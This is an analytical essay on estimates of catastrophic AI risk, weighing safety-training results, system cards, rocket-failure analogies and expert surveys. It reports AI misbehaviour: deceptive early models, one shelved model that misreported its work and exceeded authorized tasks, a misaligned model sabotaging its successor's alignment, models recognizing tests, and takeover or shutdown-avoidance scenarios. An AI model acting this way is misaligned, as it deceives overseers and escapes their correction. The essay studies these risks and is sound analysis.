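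Garriga-Alonso's "default" includes a good deal of safety work. He says developers should still do "all the obvious things" and that their current tools will probably suffice. He was impressed by a result from Cundy and Gleave, who trained lie detectors on a model's internal activity and used them to shape its reward. The rate of lying dropped from 25% to 5%. But Cotra explicitly excluded feedback on internal computation from her baseline, so this result supports the view that countermeasures work.

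A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* makes much the same case. He thinks current investment is working, but also that "If we literally all quit now we'd be in terrible shape". Someone could hold this view and still accept Cotra's conclusion about a world without specific countermeasures. The two sides disagree instead about whether today's effort will be enough for much more capable systems.

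### Why others think it will get harder

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, started that discussion with his post *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). In it, he agrees that most current models are "pretty well aligned" but is concerned about later ones.

The optimists' plan is for each aligned model to help align its slightly more capable successor. Hubinger thinks this has a reasonable chance of working, but worries that a misaligned model could sabotage the research and align its successor to itself. That model wouldn't need to be capable of taking over the world, since it could leave that to a later one. The commenter answered that people would have plenty of time to examine a suspect model with the help of the previous one. Hubinger doubted that a model's written reasoning would always reveal sabotage, because some sabotage requires little reasoning.

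A long chain of successors also leaves less room for error than a single step. If each handover has a 95% chance of preserving alignment, and the handovers are independent, ten in a row succeed about 60% of the time. At 99% each, they succeed about 90% of the time. These odds improve if people can detect and correct mistakes between handovers, and the commenter's optimism rests largely on being able to fail many times and learn from it.

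Hubinger expects the handovers to become harder, because he thinks AI progress is exponential and so the gap between each model and the next will grow. Another commenter, who had worked on an index that combines benchmark scores, replied that progress on the index is roughly linear, and that whether the gap grows depends on the units. Hubinger conceded that the measurement is tricky, but pointed to the exponential growth in AI revenue and in the length of the tasks that models can complete. The index, revenue and task length don't directly measure how hard it is for one model to supervise the next. Although Hubinger expects harder handovers, he gives each of his particular routes to catastrophe a probability below 50%.

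Leike is more optimistic than he has ever been, but he thinks researchers are still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what current models produce. Once they can't, improving a model will be like raising its score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. He proposes building a model that is as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it, then letting it work on superintelligence. A commenter on his post objected that many copies of one model would make the same subtle mistakes, whereas human scientists make different ones and so can catch each other's.

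According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Hubinger and another safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, agree with Leike that overseeing systems smarter than people is the crucial problem. Greenblatt also thinks the level of risk depends heavily on how hard people try. If he is right, a probability of catastrophe "by default" is of little use unless the speaker says how much effort they are assuming.

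### Models before and after safety training

The most direct evidence about effort comes from comparing models with and without a particular safety measure. Leike says that early versions of Claude Opus 4 had record rates of deception, most of which Anthropic removed before release. This gives some idea of what Anthropic would have released if it had stopped earlier. But the early versions had already had some training and may have differed from the final model in other ways, so the comparison isn't a clean test of the no-safety-effort reading. Leike also says it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as capable, so good behaviour doesn't follow automatically from capability.

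Garriga-Alonso quotes a study by the research group FAR AI on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The study found that, without explicit safety training, larger models are not consistently more robust against these attacks. When they do get such training, they learn more from each example than smaller ones.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested how well AI agents could themselves develop training to reduce alignment failures. The agents proposed training methods and data for ten common failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and vulnerability to jailbreaks. They had to improve several safety scores at once while largely preserving the model's general abilities.

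The agents, which were versions of Claude, found fixes for each of the ten failures, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The best methods also did well on tests the agents had not seen, in simulated conversations with a hostile user, and on models more than four times as large. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%.

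*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier system that also reduced sycophancy, political bias and jailbreaks with little human help. In both studies, the starting scores show how a model behaves without the added training. They would show how it behaves with no safety effort at all only if it had received no earlier safety training. The improvements are evidence about business as usual, since they suggest that developers can now fix many known faults with little effort.

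Chen and colleagues chose these failures because public benchmarks already measure them. Their result is strong evidence that AI systems can fix faults people know how to measure. It is much weaker evidence about Leike's hard case, in which people no longer understand what a model is doing, or about a model that behaves well because it recognizes that it is being tested.

### Released models and a shelved one

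Published safety assessments show what current safety efforts achieve. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) rated the model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reported no new concerning alignment properties and noted that the company had rated its more capable Claude Fable 5 as very low risk. According to the review *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic also rated Opus 5's risk as very low, but higher than for the models it released before Claude Mythos Preview.

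These ratings cannot show what the models would have been like without the safety work. A low risk could reflect a model's limited abilities as well as good goals, so a far more capable model with the same training might not be safe. The rise in the ratings is compatible with Leike's finding that models have become better aligned, because a more capable model can do more harm if something goes wrong.

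Some of the evidence behind such ratings is also open to question. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier model's assessment, argues that the assessment is more reassuring than its evidence justifies. The paper casts doubt on whether some of the tests measure what they are supposed to, and points out that the model may recognize tests and that the AI judges are very similar to the model they assess. It does not conclude that the model was unsafe.

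A model that a company decides not to release is a different kind of evidence. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. The model sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations (Free Press Journal, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). It had improved in other ways, such as being less inclined to give up on hard tasks (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*).

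Astra is a setback for the idea that each new model will be better aligned than the last. OpenAI was making a serious safety effort, and its training still produced a model that was worse than the previous one in important respects. But the company's tests caught the problem, and it changed its plans. Both the training result and the company's response belong to the business-as-usual baseline, which includes the decisions companies make after training. If OpenAI hadn't run the tests, or had been unwilling to act on them, the model would presumably have gone on sale in October.

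An unreleased model still poses some risk, because its developer can use it internally. In Cotra's story, the danger comes largely from the copies of Alex that do research for Magma. Unlike Astra, Alex passed all of its safety tests.

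## Engineering analogies in which failure is the default

Another way to argue for the default claim is to compare AI with other kinds of engineering. A rocket will miss the Moon unless its engineers get many things right, and some writers think building a safe superintelligence is similar, with higher stakes. If they are right, one could expect failure without knowing exactly how training would go wrong.

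### From Moon rockets to computer security

The rocket analogy comes from MIRI. The 2015 essay *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* divides a Moon mission into three jobs. Engineers have to reach escape velocity safely, choose a landing site, and do the "rocket alignment" work of getting there. Pointing the nose at the Moon is not enough, because the Moon moves and gravity bends the rocket's path. Yudkowsky later published a dialogue about rocket alignment, set in a world whose engineers have built powerful rockets by trial and error. They haven't discovered Newton's laws or calculus, so they can't work out where the rockets will go.

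Missing the Moon would not be a catastrophe, and engineers could try again. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book therefore also discusses space probes, which nobody can repair after launch. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, explains in his review of the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the engineers of a Mars lander can only approximate landing conditions in their tests. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* describes Mars Observer, a probe that cost $813 million and left Earth in September 1992. It went silent after 330 days, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that a valve had leaked fuel and oxidizer vapours into the feed lines, and that the mixture exploded when the engine restarted.

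The book also discusses nuclear reactors, in which each generation of neutrons splits atoms and so releases the next. If every generation is 1% larger than the last, the reaction grows about 21,000-fold in 1,000 generations, and if every generation is 1% smaller, it practically dies out in that time. Adler points out that nuclear scientists know exactly where this threshold is, while nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before it becomes immensely dangerous.

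The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues against experts who dismiss the danger in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, has also compared AI with bridges. Civil engineers don't treat keeping bridges up as a separate speciality, and he thinks AI researchers should also regard safety as part of the job. But a bridge is an awkward example of failure by default. Most ways of arranging steel would collapse under traffic, yet a new bridge will almost certainly stand, because ordinary bridge building already includes the safety work.

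Yudkowsky's comparison with computer security is about hidden flaws. If a program misbehaves on one input in a billion, ordinary users may never come across that input, but an attacker will look for it. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope argues that most fields are unlike computer security, and that a model in training doesn't face an adversary as a computer system does. He thinks raising a child is a closer comparison. Users may attack a model after its release, but the model doesn't readily help them. Pope's objection is good unless the model itself is working against its developers, in which case they do have an adversary.

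These comparisons support roughly the same argument:

1. Only a small share of the possible designs work.
2. People find the working designs only by deliberate effort.
3. After the first critical attempt, nobody can correct the mistakes.

So, the argument goes, the first attempt will be fatal unless people make an extraordinary effort beforehand.

### What launch records show

Almost any random arrangement of a rocket's parts would fail to fly. As with the counting arguments about goals, this is weak evidence about the designs that people actually choose, and launch records are a better guide to how those designs perform.

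Cross and Vesely (2018), in the NASA paper *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, looked at first and second flights by developers with at least five earlier successes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, separates experienced developers from new ones in its *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005). A later FAA draft, *Probability of Failure Analysis*, sorts new operators by whether they had built a rocket before and whether the engine was new. The Aerospace Corporation (2019) gives figures for the first flights of small rockets.

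| Flights | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| First two, experienced developers (Cross and Vesely) | 15 of 151 | 10% |
| First two, experienced developers worldwide, 1980–2002 (FAA, 2005) | 5 of 18 | 28% |
| First two, new operators (FAA, later draft) | 19 of 67 | 28% |
| First only, small rockets (The Aerospace Corporation) | 4 of 11 | 36% |
| First two, riskiest group of new operators (FAA, later draft) | 10 of 14 | 71% |
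| First two, developers with no earlier success, 1980–2002 (FAA, 2005) | 8 of 11 | 73% |

The rates differ partly because the sources define a new rocket differently. Cross and Vesely include existing rockets with a new engine or upper stage, which helps explain their low figure. Seradata's *Analysis and Data*, from about 2013, counts only brand-new designs and finds that half of their maiden flights since 1990 failed, but only 3 in 10 since 2000.

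All of these teams made a serious effort before launching, so the rates are evidence about business as usual in rocketry, not about a world without safety effort. There is some evidence that more effort before launch helps. According to the FAA, developers who prefer to "fail fast" have more failures on early flights than those who try to fix weaknesses beforehand. But developers may choose to fail fast precisely when a crash would be cheap, and the approach makes sense only if they can build another rocket.

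Teams that have never succeeded before fail most often, and MIRI thinks everybody is in that position with superintelligence. The Space Review warns against judging today's new rockets by the earliest orbital launches, because back then "essentially no one knew how" to build a successful one. Those early launches may be the fairer comparison for superintelligence. An optimist could reply that AI companies have already released many models, so the next one is more like a familiar rocket with a new engine.

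Cross and Vesely also give reason to doubt a company's own risk estimate before a first attempt. Standard risk assessments have greatly underestimated failures on early flights, because they describe a mature rocket whose early faults engineers have already found and fixed. An average rocket's risk on its first flight can be ten times as high as its risk once mature.

A model of a hypothetical two-stage rocket with five liquid-fuel engines and two solid-fuel motors shows how small risks add up. On past early flights, about 1% of first-stage liquid engines and 2% of upper-stage ones failed. Adding the risks from every engine, the electronics, the separation of the stages and so on gives a 13.4% chance of failure, or about 1 in 7. In the model, this falls to 1 in 14 after one flight without a failure, and to 1 in 75 after ten. The Aerospace Corporation's analysis of more than 800 launches also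 finds that experience is one of the most significant influences on reliability. Commercial aviation became much safer in a similar way, as investigators worked out why aircraft had crashed and manufacturers corrected the faults.

Engineers can do some of this learning on the ground. Cross and Vesely allow credit for parts that have a good record on other rockets, which in their example cuts the risk of the first flight from 13.4% to about 9%. How much credit to give is a matter of judgment, and they warn that new technologies may fail in ways nobody has seen.

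A 9% chance of killing everyone would be intolerable. Adler thinks even 1 or 2% would be "absolutely outlandish", if the estimate were right and people could do something about it. But at 9%, catastrophe would still be far from the most likely outcome, and the failure rate in the rocket records is that high only because it includes failed flights that mostly harmed nobody.

### Machines that work too well

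A badly designed machine usually doesn't work. A flawed rocket may explode on the launch pad, and a badly written chess program loses. The catastrophe predicted for AI would require a system that pursues the wrong goal extremely well, as Omohundro's chess robot does. If flaws were as common in a system's abilities as in its goals, many failed attempts at superintelligence would produce something too stupid to be dangerous.

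The FAA makes a similar distinction between a failed mission and a danger to the public. If a satellite reaches orbit and then doesn't work, the mission has failed but the public was never in danger. The FAA counts a flight as a failure when the rocket drops debris outside the planned area, even if it delivers its satellite perfectly. A misaligned superintelligence would resemble that rocket, because it could do a task well and still endanger people. It would also resemble a runaway reactor, which fails by producing too much power, but unlike a reactor, it might plan to avoid being shut down.

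Defenders of the analogy can answer that developers test and select for capability much more directly than for goals. If a model writes a program that crashes, the developers see the failure and keep training, but they discover a wrong goal only when it shows in the model's behaviour. Suppose a system starts with 100 flaws in its abilities and 100 in its goals, and testing removes 95% of the ability flaws but only 60% of the goal flaws. Of the 45 flaws that remain, 40 are in its goals.

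This answer explains how a system could end up both brilliant and misaligned, but not how bad the remaining flaws would be. They could range from a tendency to flatter people to a desire to control the world's computers. The two kinds of testing also overlap, for the same reason that safety work is hard to separate from product work. The answer is most convincing for goals that don't affect a model's work until it is powerful, like those Cotra imagined for Alex. Launch records can't settle whether training produces such goals.

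### Growing a system instead of building it

Soares says that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them. As he explained on Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), programmers write the process that uses data to shape a model, but they don't write the resulting model. If it tries to escape from the laboratory, they can't find the line of code responsible and switch it off. When ChatGPT flattered its users too much, he said, OpenAI instructed it to stop, but this largely didn't work.

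On this view, AI is harder than rocketry. Investigators could trace the loss of Mars Observer to a probable leak without recovering the probe, because engineers had chosen its parts and knew what each one did. Nobody can yet do the same for a large neural network. The book also adds ice cream to MIRI's example of evolution and junk food. In Adler's retelling, someone might have predicted that humans would evolve a taste for fat and sugar, but probably not that they would prefer them frozen.

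But the analogy is also weaker because models are grown. Nobody knows how to design a capable language model part by part, yet training produces them, so people can find working designs without understanding them. Perhaps training can produce acceptable goals too, as Pope's comparison with children suggests, since parents don't understand their children's brains either. Unlike models, children start with brains that evolution has shaped for life among other people, though models do learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

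Developers can also change how a system behaves without being able to edit it. Soares said that developers have "very little ability" to replace behaviour they dislike with behaviour they like. His claim is hard to reconcile with the drop in blackmail that Leike reported three months later.

The podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, similarly objected that each version of GPT had been easier to control than the last. Soares replied that, as in Cotra's story, a model would look better in training whether or not it cared about the right things. Early humans presumably had more surviving children as they became cleverer, but an observer couldn't have inferred from this whether their descendants would invent birth control. He thinks odd failures are more informative. When asked what to do about a user with symptoms of psychosis, chatbots say they would tell the person to get some sleep, but in real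 conversations some of them do something different. This is decent evidence that training had not produced quite what the developers wanted, but much weaker evidence that a more capable model would want something incompatible with human survival.

### Whether there will be a second try

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky claimed that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". His and Soares's book describes this as a gap between "before" and "after". Before, an AI is too weak to kill everyone, so developers can test their ideas and learn from mistakes. After, it would succeed if it tried, so their methods must already work. If a space probe fails, the agency can build another, but if a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to try again.

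The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the claim that alignment must work on the first critical try with the claim that people can't learn anything about alignment from failures before that. In a passage quoted by a commenter on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Christiano predicts that researchers will learn a lot from trial and error. Apollo 11 shows that this can work. It landed people on the Moon on the first attempt, after earlier missions had rehearsed nearly everything except the final descent.

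Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that experiments teach something. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that an AI's mind is likely to change a lot as it becomes a superintelligence, and that any successors it creates may differ even more. Lessons from the weaker system therefore carry over only if some untested theory about those changes is right. A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* argues that gradual progress doesn't remove the problem, because sooner or later "failure kills the observer".

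The FAA's rules for rockets suggest a way to express this disagreement in numbers. When a developer changes a rocket, its earlier flights can count for less, with a weight between 0 (irrelevant) and 1 (fully relevant). A new joint makes little difference, but the step from SpaceX's Falcon 1 to its much larger Falcon 9 was big enough to make the old flights less relevant or even irrelevant. The FAA also accepts estimates that start from one imaginary failure in two imaginary flights and then add the real ones. Suppose, as an illustration, that 20 AI systems in a row have caused no disaster, and that each counts as w of a flight. The estimated risk for the next one is

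1 / (2 + 20w).

If the earlier systems are fully relevant, the estimated probability of failure is about 4.5%. If each counts for a tenth, it is 25%, and if they are irrelevant, it is 50%. The 50% comes from the FAA's starting assumption and is not an estimate for AI, but the example shows how much the result depends on w, the weight given to each earlier system. Christiano presumably thinks w is fairly high, while Yudkowsky presumably thinks it is close to zero for the system that matters. Smaller steps between systems should raise w, which is the best argument for gradual deployment.

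Gradual deployment could also give people more time. A commenter on MIRI's *The Problem* thinks that three years of working with near-human AI before it became obviously superintelligent would make a takeover look about a third as likely. Lawfare lists three questions that the book doesn't settle, including what happens before the first superhuman system. Developers might, for example, learn to detect a misaligned system and switch it off before it could escape. Adler objects that the detection scheme would then have to work the first time, though he is torn because he feels it should be possible to add some robustness.

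There may also be no single critical try. *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) ties the idea of a critical try to the first moment, if there is one, when AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. In one version, a single AI could do this without anyone's cooperation. That moment might never come if many systems with different goals keep each other in check, but several systems could still take over by acting together.

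A long record of success can mislead people when conditions change. The space shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger broke up in January 1986, after a launch on an unusually cold morning. On earlier flights, hot gas had leaked past the rubber seals in the boosters, and the leaks were related to temperature. The engineers who built the boosters warned against launching in the cold, but the managers launched anyway. The FAA cites the boosters as an example of a system that may be reliable within a limited range of conditions and less reliable outside it.

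## Risk estimates and the baselines they assume

The philosopher Toby Ord published one of the best-known sets of estimates in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the probability of an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 6. Unaligned AI was the largest single risk on his list, at about 1 in 10. Both figures are forecasts that allow for the efforts he expects people to make as the dangers grow.

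Ord also considered a business-as-usual baseline, in which concern and resources stayed where they were. On that baseline, he wrote, his estimates would have been "substantially higher", and humanity would be heading for Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun. He expects people to remove one bullet in time, and thinks they might just manage to remove the other if they really try. He chose instead to forecast what he expected to happen, because business-as-usual figures would have overstated the actual chance of a catastrophe.

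Two bullets in six chambers make the total existential risk under business as usual about 1 in 3. The comparison gives no separate figure for AI, but one can work out limits. If the risk from AI is 10% and is independent of the other risks, the others must come to about 7% for the total to be 1 in 6. The business-as-usual risk from AI would then be between 10%, if the second bullet had nothing to do with AI, and 28%, if it were due entirely to AI.

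### Ord and MIRI

MIRI's figure of over 90% has a different baseline, in which there is no aggressive near-term policy response. The two figures could in principle both be right, but someone who accepted both would have to be at least 89% sure of an aggressive response even if that response removed all the danger, and about 94% sure if it left a 5% risk. MIRI, which thinks the pace of AI has caught governments "flat-footed", doesn't write as if it were that confident.

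Ord's and MIRI's estimates also differ under business as usual, with Ord's at most 28% and MIRI's over 90%. Timing might explain part of the gap, but the two still disagree about how dangerous AI is. Ord thought there was a substantial chance that AGI would arrive only after this century, while MIRI's figure has no end date. If he had put that chance at a half, for example, his 28% would become 56% for a century in which AGI does arrive. But Ord also counts catastrophes that people survive, so his figure for extinction alone would be lower.

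### Over 10% in ten years

In September 2026, after a colleague resigned from Anthropic in protest, Evan Hubinger wrote on X that AI could kill all humans. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he added, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He stated no baseline. He then said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for solving alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. This sounds like a reason for his estimate rather than a condition on it, so the figure is most naturally read as a forecast.

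Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reported a 10% chance "without proper safeguards", dropping Hubinger's "more than" and adding a condition that isn't in his post. If Hubinger had meant the figure to apply only without proper safeguards, his overall forecast could be much lower. For example, it would be 5% if there were an even chance of proper safeguards that worked perfectly. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* was more careful, reporting that the figure was Hubinger's own and not Anthropic's, and that he considered the risk from current models low.

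Hubinger's figure is close to Ord's but covers ten years rather than a century. A steady risk of 10% per decade would add up to 65% over a hundred years, but there's no reason to expect the risk to be steady. Hubinger is worried about superintelligence, and if it arrives soon and people survive its arrival, later decades might be much safer. Converting his figure into one for the century therefore requires a view about when the danger comes. Still, he puts at least as much risk into one decade as Ord put into ten, and for a narrower outcome. Some of that difference may come from the six years of AI progress between the two estimates, in which case Ord might now give a higher figure.

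One person can also give two very different numbers. MIRI quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that, if he were advising governments, he would put a 10% chance on AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. In April 2024 he said he actually thought the risk "of the existential threat" was more than 50%. The two figures may be consistent, because the second has no time limit and an existential threat could include more than extinction. He didn't say in either case what he was assuming about how people would respond.

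The choice of outcome can matter as much as the baseline. In early 2026 Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. That sounds far more pessimistic than Hubinger's estimate, but people could survive a takeover. Shlegeris's colleague Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive on average, with around a 25% chance of human extinction, and Shlegeris mostly agrees. Multiplying 35% by 25% gives an extinction risk of about 9%, close to Hubinger's figure. The gap may be slightly larger than it looks, because Greenblatt's 25% covers the 300 years after a takeover.

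### Researchers who expected safety by default

Rohin Shah gave his figure of roughly 90% in one of a series of interviews that AI Impacts held in 2019 with relatively optimistic people. The other interviewees were Ernest Davis, Paul Christiano, Adam Gleave and Robin Hanson. In *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, Bergal (2020) reports that all five seemed to expect AI to develop without sudden jumps. Shah said he would be "pretty worried" if a system twice as capable as a human were followed within months by one 10,000 times as capable.

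So their "default" already assumes gradual progress and a good deal of future work. Gleave expected that there would naturally be hundreds of times more people working on the problem nearer the time. But he also thought AI researchers cared too much about flashy results, and he trusted fields such as aeronautical engineering more to get reliability right "by default". Bergal noticed that many of the reasons for optimism weren't technical. For example, the interviewees expected researchers to stop and repair a broken system instead of patching it and releasing it again. An economist or a sociologist might be better placed to judge whether they would. Her impression was that MIRI's researchers expected fast progress and hasty patches. This is a disagreement about how companies behave, and evidence about how they have handled past faults could help settle it.

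Shah's 90% implies a risk of 10%, the same as Ord's figure for AI. But Shah's figure assumes no extra work by longtermists and covers only extinction by an AI that works against people. According to AI Impacts, it was "extremely rough", and Shah gave it before taking other researchers' opinions into account. Doing so can change an estimate. Someone who thinks the risk is 2% on her own reasoning, but respects colleagues who say 30%, might reasonably report 10%. Shah later said that he and the philosopher Will MacAskill had very different numbers but agreed about most things except how to combine the considerations.

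"Safety by default" may also be a misleading name for a 10% risk. Ord recounts that in 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when asked, said he meant 10%. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it.

### What the surveys asked

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it might have been because of too little technical safety research, and how likely it was that this would happen because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

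Bensinger's first question asked people to compare the future they expected with one in which humanity made a huge effort, such as ten thousand leading researchers working for 200 years before anyone built AGI. That comparison doesn't fit any of the four readings of "default". Suppose that misaligned AI ruins 300 of 1,000 futures, and that such an effort would have saved 200 of them. The answer to the first question is then 20%, and the answer to the second is 30%. Neither figure is an estimate of the risk if people did less safety research than they do now.

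Several respondents gave very different answers to the two questions. One gave 20% and 90%, reasoning that enough research was necessary but far from sufficient. Another gave 15% and 30%, explaining that the first answer assumed the researchers would hand a blueprint to the people building AGI, who might not follow it. If the researchers built it themselves, this respondent would answer about 30% to both. A third wasn't sure whether the second question compared a world where AI systems do what people want with "the default" or with a world that makes a serious effort at alignment.

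The outcome in Bensinger's question also caused problems. One respondent pointed out that a future could be far better than the present and still drastically worse than it might have been. Such a future would count as a loss under the question, though hardly anyone would call it doom.

Another survey of the field at about the same time asked for the probability of any kind of existential catastrophe from AI. That should include nearly everything in Bensinger's questions, so the answers should have been at least as high. But the median was 10%, lower than the median for either of his questions. The surveys defined the outcome somewhat differently and had different respondents, and we can't tell from the comparison which difference caused the gap.

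AI Impacts found something similar within a single survey, conducted in autumn 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Some gave the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and their median answer was 5%. Others gave the probability that this would happen through people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%, even though one route to an outcome can't be more probable than all the routes together. Presumably a description of how things could go wrong makes a disaster easier to imagine. If a few extra words can double the median, a difference between 5% and 10% in two surveys is weak evidence that the respondents disagree. Neither question included assumptions about safety work or regulation.

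Critics have objected to the survey's emphasis on extinction. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some researchers suspected that the framing was influenced partly by AI Impacts' funders, who have supported campaigns about existential risk. Katja Grace answered that there should be at least one survey on whether AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that it need not replace work on other harms. That is a good reason to ask the question, but the results are still sensitive to wording.

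A February 2026 survey of a much smaller group produced much higher estimates. Fifty-nine people attending a summit on existential risk estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question didn't mention AI, and one respondent said most of the probability came from things like nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. These estimates should therefore be compared with Ord's 1 in 6 for all existential risks rather than his 1 in 10 for AI. Respondents also disagreed about what counted as disempowerment, and some excluded a future in which people no longer held power but human values still shaped events. People who think the risk is tiny seldom go to summits about it, so the median is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe.

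### A research ban as a way to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, work out the risk from the ways in which humanity could survive. They describe four "survival stories":

1. Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. Extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
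4. People can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. The probability of this is the chance that the first story fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each of these chances is 50%, the result is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

The paper's figures already include a policy response, because the second story is a ban. Estimates that leave out the ban are closer to MIRI's baseline. The first column below gives the paper's figures, in which each set of assumptions is represented by an invented character. The second column gives the figures with no possibility of a ban and everything else unchanged.

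| Character | Risk if a ban is possible | Risk without a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| "Alignment fan" | 21.6% | 27% |
| "Cultural plateau fan", who has most hope of a ban | 47.9% | 68.4% |
| Pessimist | 65.6% | 72.9% |

Even the pessimist, who gives each story a 10% chance, arrives at an estimate below MIRI's 90%. Reaching 90% without a ban would require giving each of the other three stories only about a 3.5% chance. So the possibility of a ban explains only a small part of the gap between MIRI's estimate and those of the more moderate characters.

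Removing the ban while keeping everything else the same is a simplification. Cappelen and colleagues think a bad accident is one of the likelier ways to get a ban. They imagine a safety measure that stops an AI system from destroying a city in 2030, so nobody is alarmed enough to halt development, and a more powerful system destroys humanity in 2040. In this scenario better safety work makes a ban less likely, so a world without a ban may also differ from ours in how safe its earlier systems were.

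"AI Survival Stories" concludes that the risk is significant, "for example at least 5%", which is a lower limit and not a best guess. Its main argument is that optimists have to be very confident in at least one reason humanity would survive. Suppose there is an 80% chance that scientific barriers or a ban keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. The total risk is then under 5% only if the chance of surviving extremely powerful AI is above 75%.

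The 5% covers a few thousand years, and it counts extinction, near-extinction, and the loss of people's ability to direct their own lives. A low risk is much harder to achieve over such a long period. A yearly risk of 0.1% comes to about 10% over a century but 95% over 3,000 years. A ban would also have to last that long, which makes it harder to count on. Someone could easily agree with Ord that the risk this century is 10% and still put the risk over several thousand years above 50%.

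In a reply to the paper, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that one successful story may not be enough. She compares some AI risks to a financial crisis, in which banks gradually become more fragile until a shock brings many down together. AI systems spread through the economy, politics and the armed forces could weaken society in the same way even if none were extremely powerful, so scientific barriers to extremely powerful AI would leave some of the danger in place. If there were a 4% risk of this kind whenever the first story succeeded, the moderate optimist's total would rise from 6.25% to 8.25%. Vredenburgh would also count a future in which people survive with very low wellbeing, which would raise the total further.

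### Whether such percentages are unscientific

Hussein Abbass, a professor of computing at UNSW Canberra, calls predictions like Hubinger's "absolutely unscientific" in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, explains why someone might agree. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Yet people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic will assume it is an expert estimate.

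An insurer who puts the risk of a house fire at 0.3% can check that figure against thousands of houses, but nobody can check an estimate of the risk of human extinction this way. Ord presents his figures as best guesses about the order of magnitude. The survey results show that a person's guess may also depend on how the question is worded.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that one can make progress by splitting the question into smaller ones. That helps only if the smaller questions are easier. Their characters' estimates range from 0.01% to 66%, so splitting the question hasn't produced an objective answer. But it does show what an overall estimate assumes. An optimist who puts the risk under 5% may not have noticed that she needs 75% confidence in alignment or oversight, and once she sees this, she can ask whether she is that confident.

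Someone who declines to give a number is still making a judgement about the risk. Abbass also said that the situation "is still controllable, and it can be managed", which is a view about the same future, based on the same lack of precedents. A government deciding whether to restrict AI has to act on a view of this kind. If one minister thinks the risk is "real" and another thinks it's "remote", they might both mean 10%, like Fermi and Rabi, and they won't find out until someone gives a number.

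Numerical estimates also let us calculate how strong evidence must be to justify a change of mind. Ord notes that someone who puts the risk from AI at 1% is closer to his own estimate of 10% than it seems. Moving from 1% to 10% takes evidence 11 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. That is a lot to expect from one experiment but not from a few years of research. Moving from 0.01% to 10% would take evidence about 1,100 times as likely.

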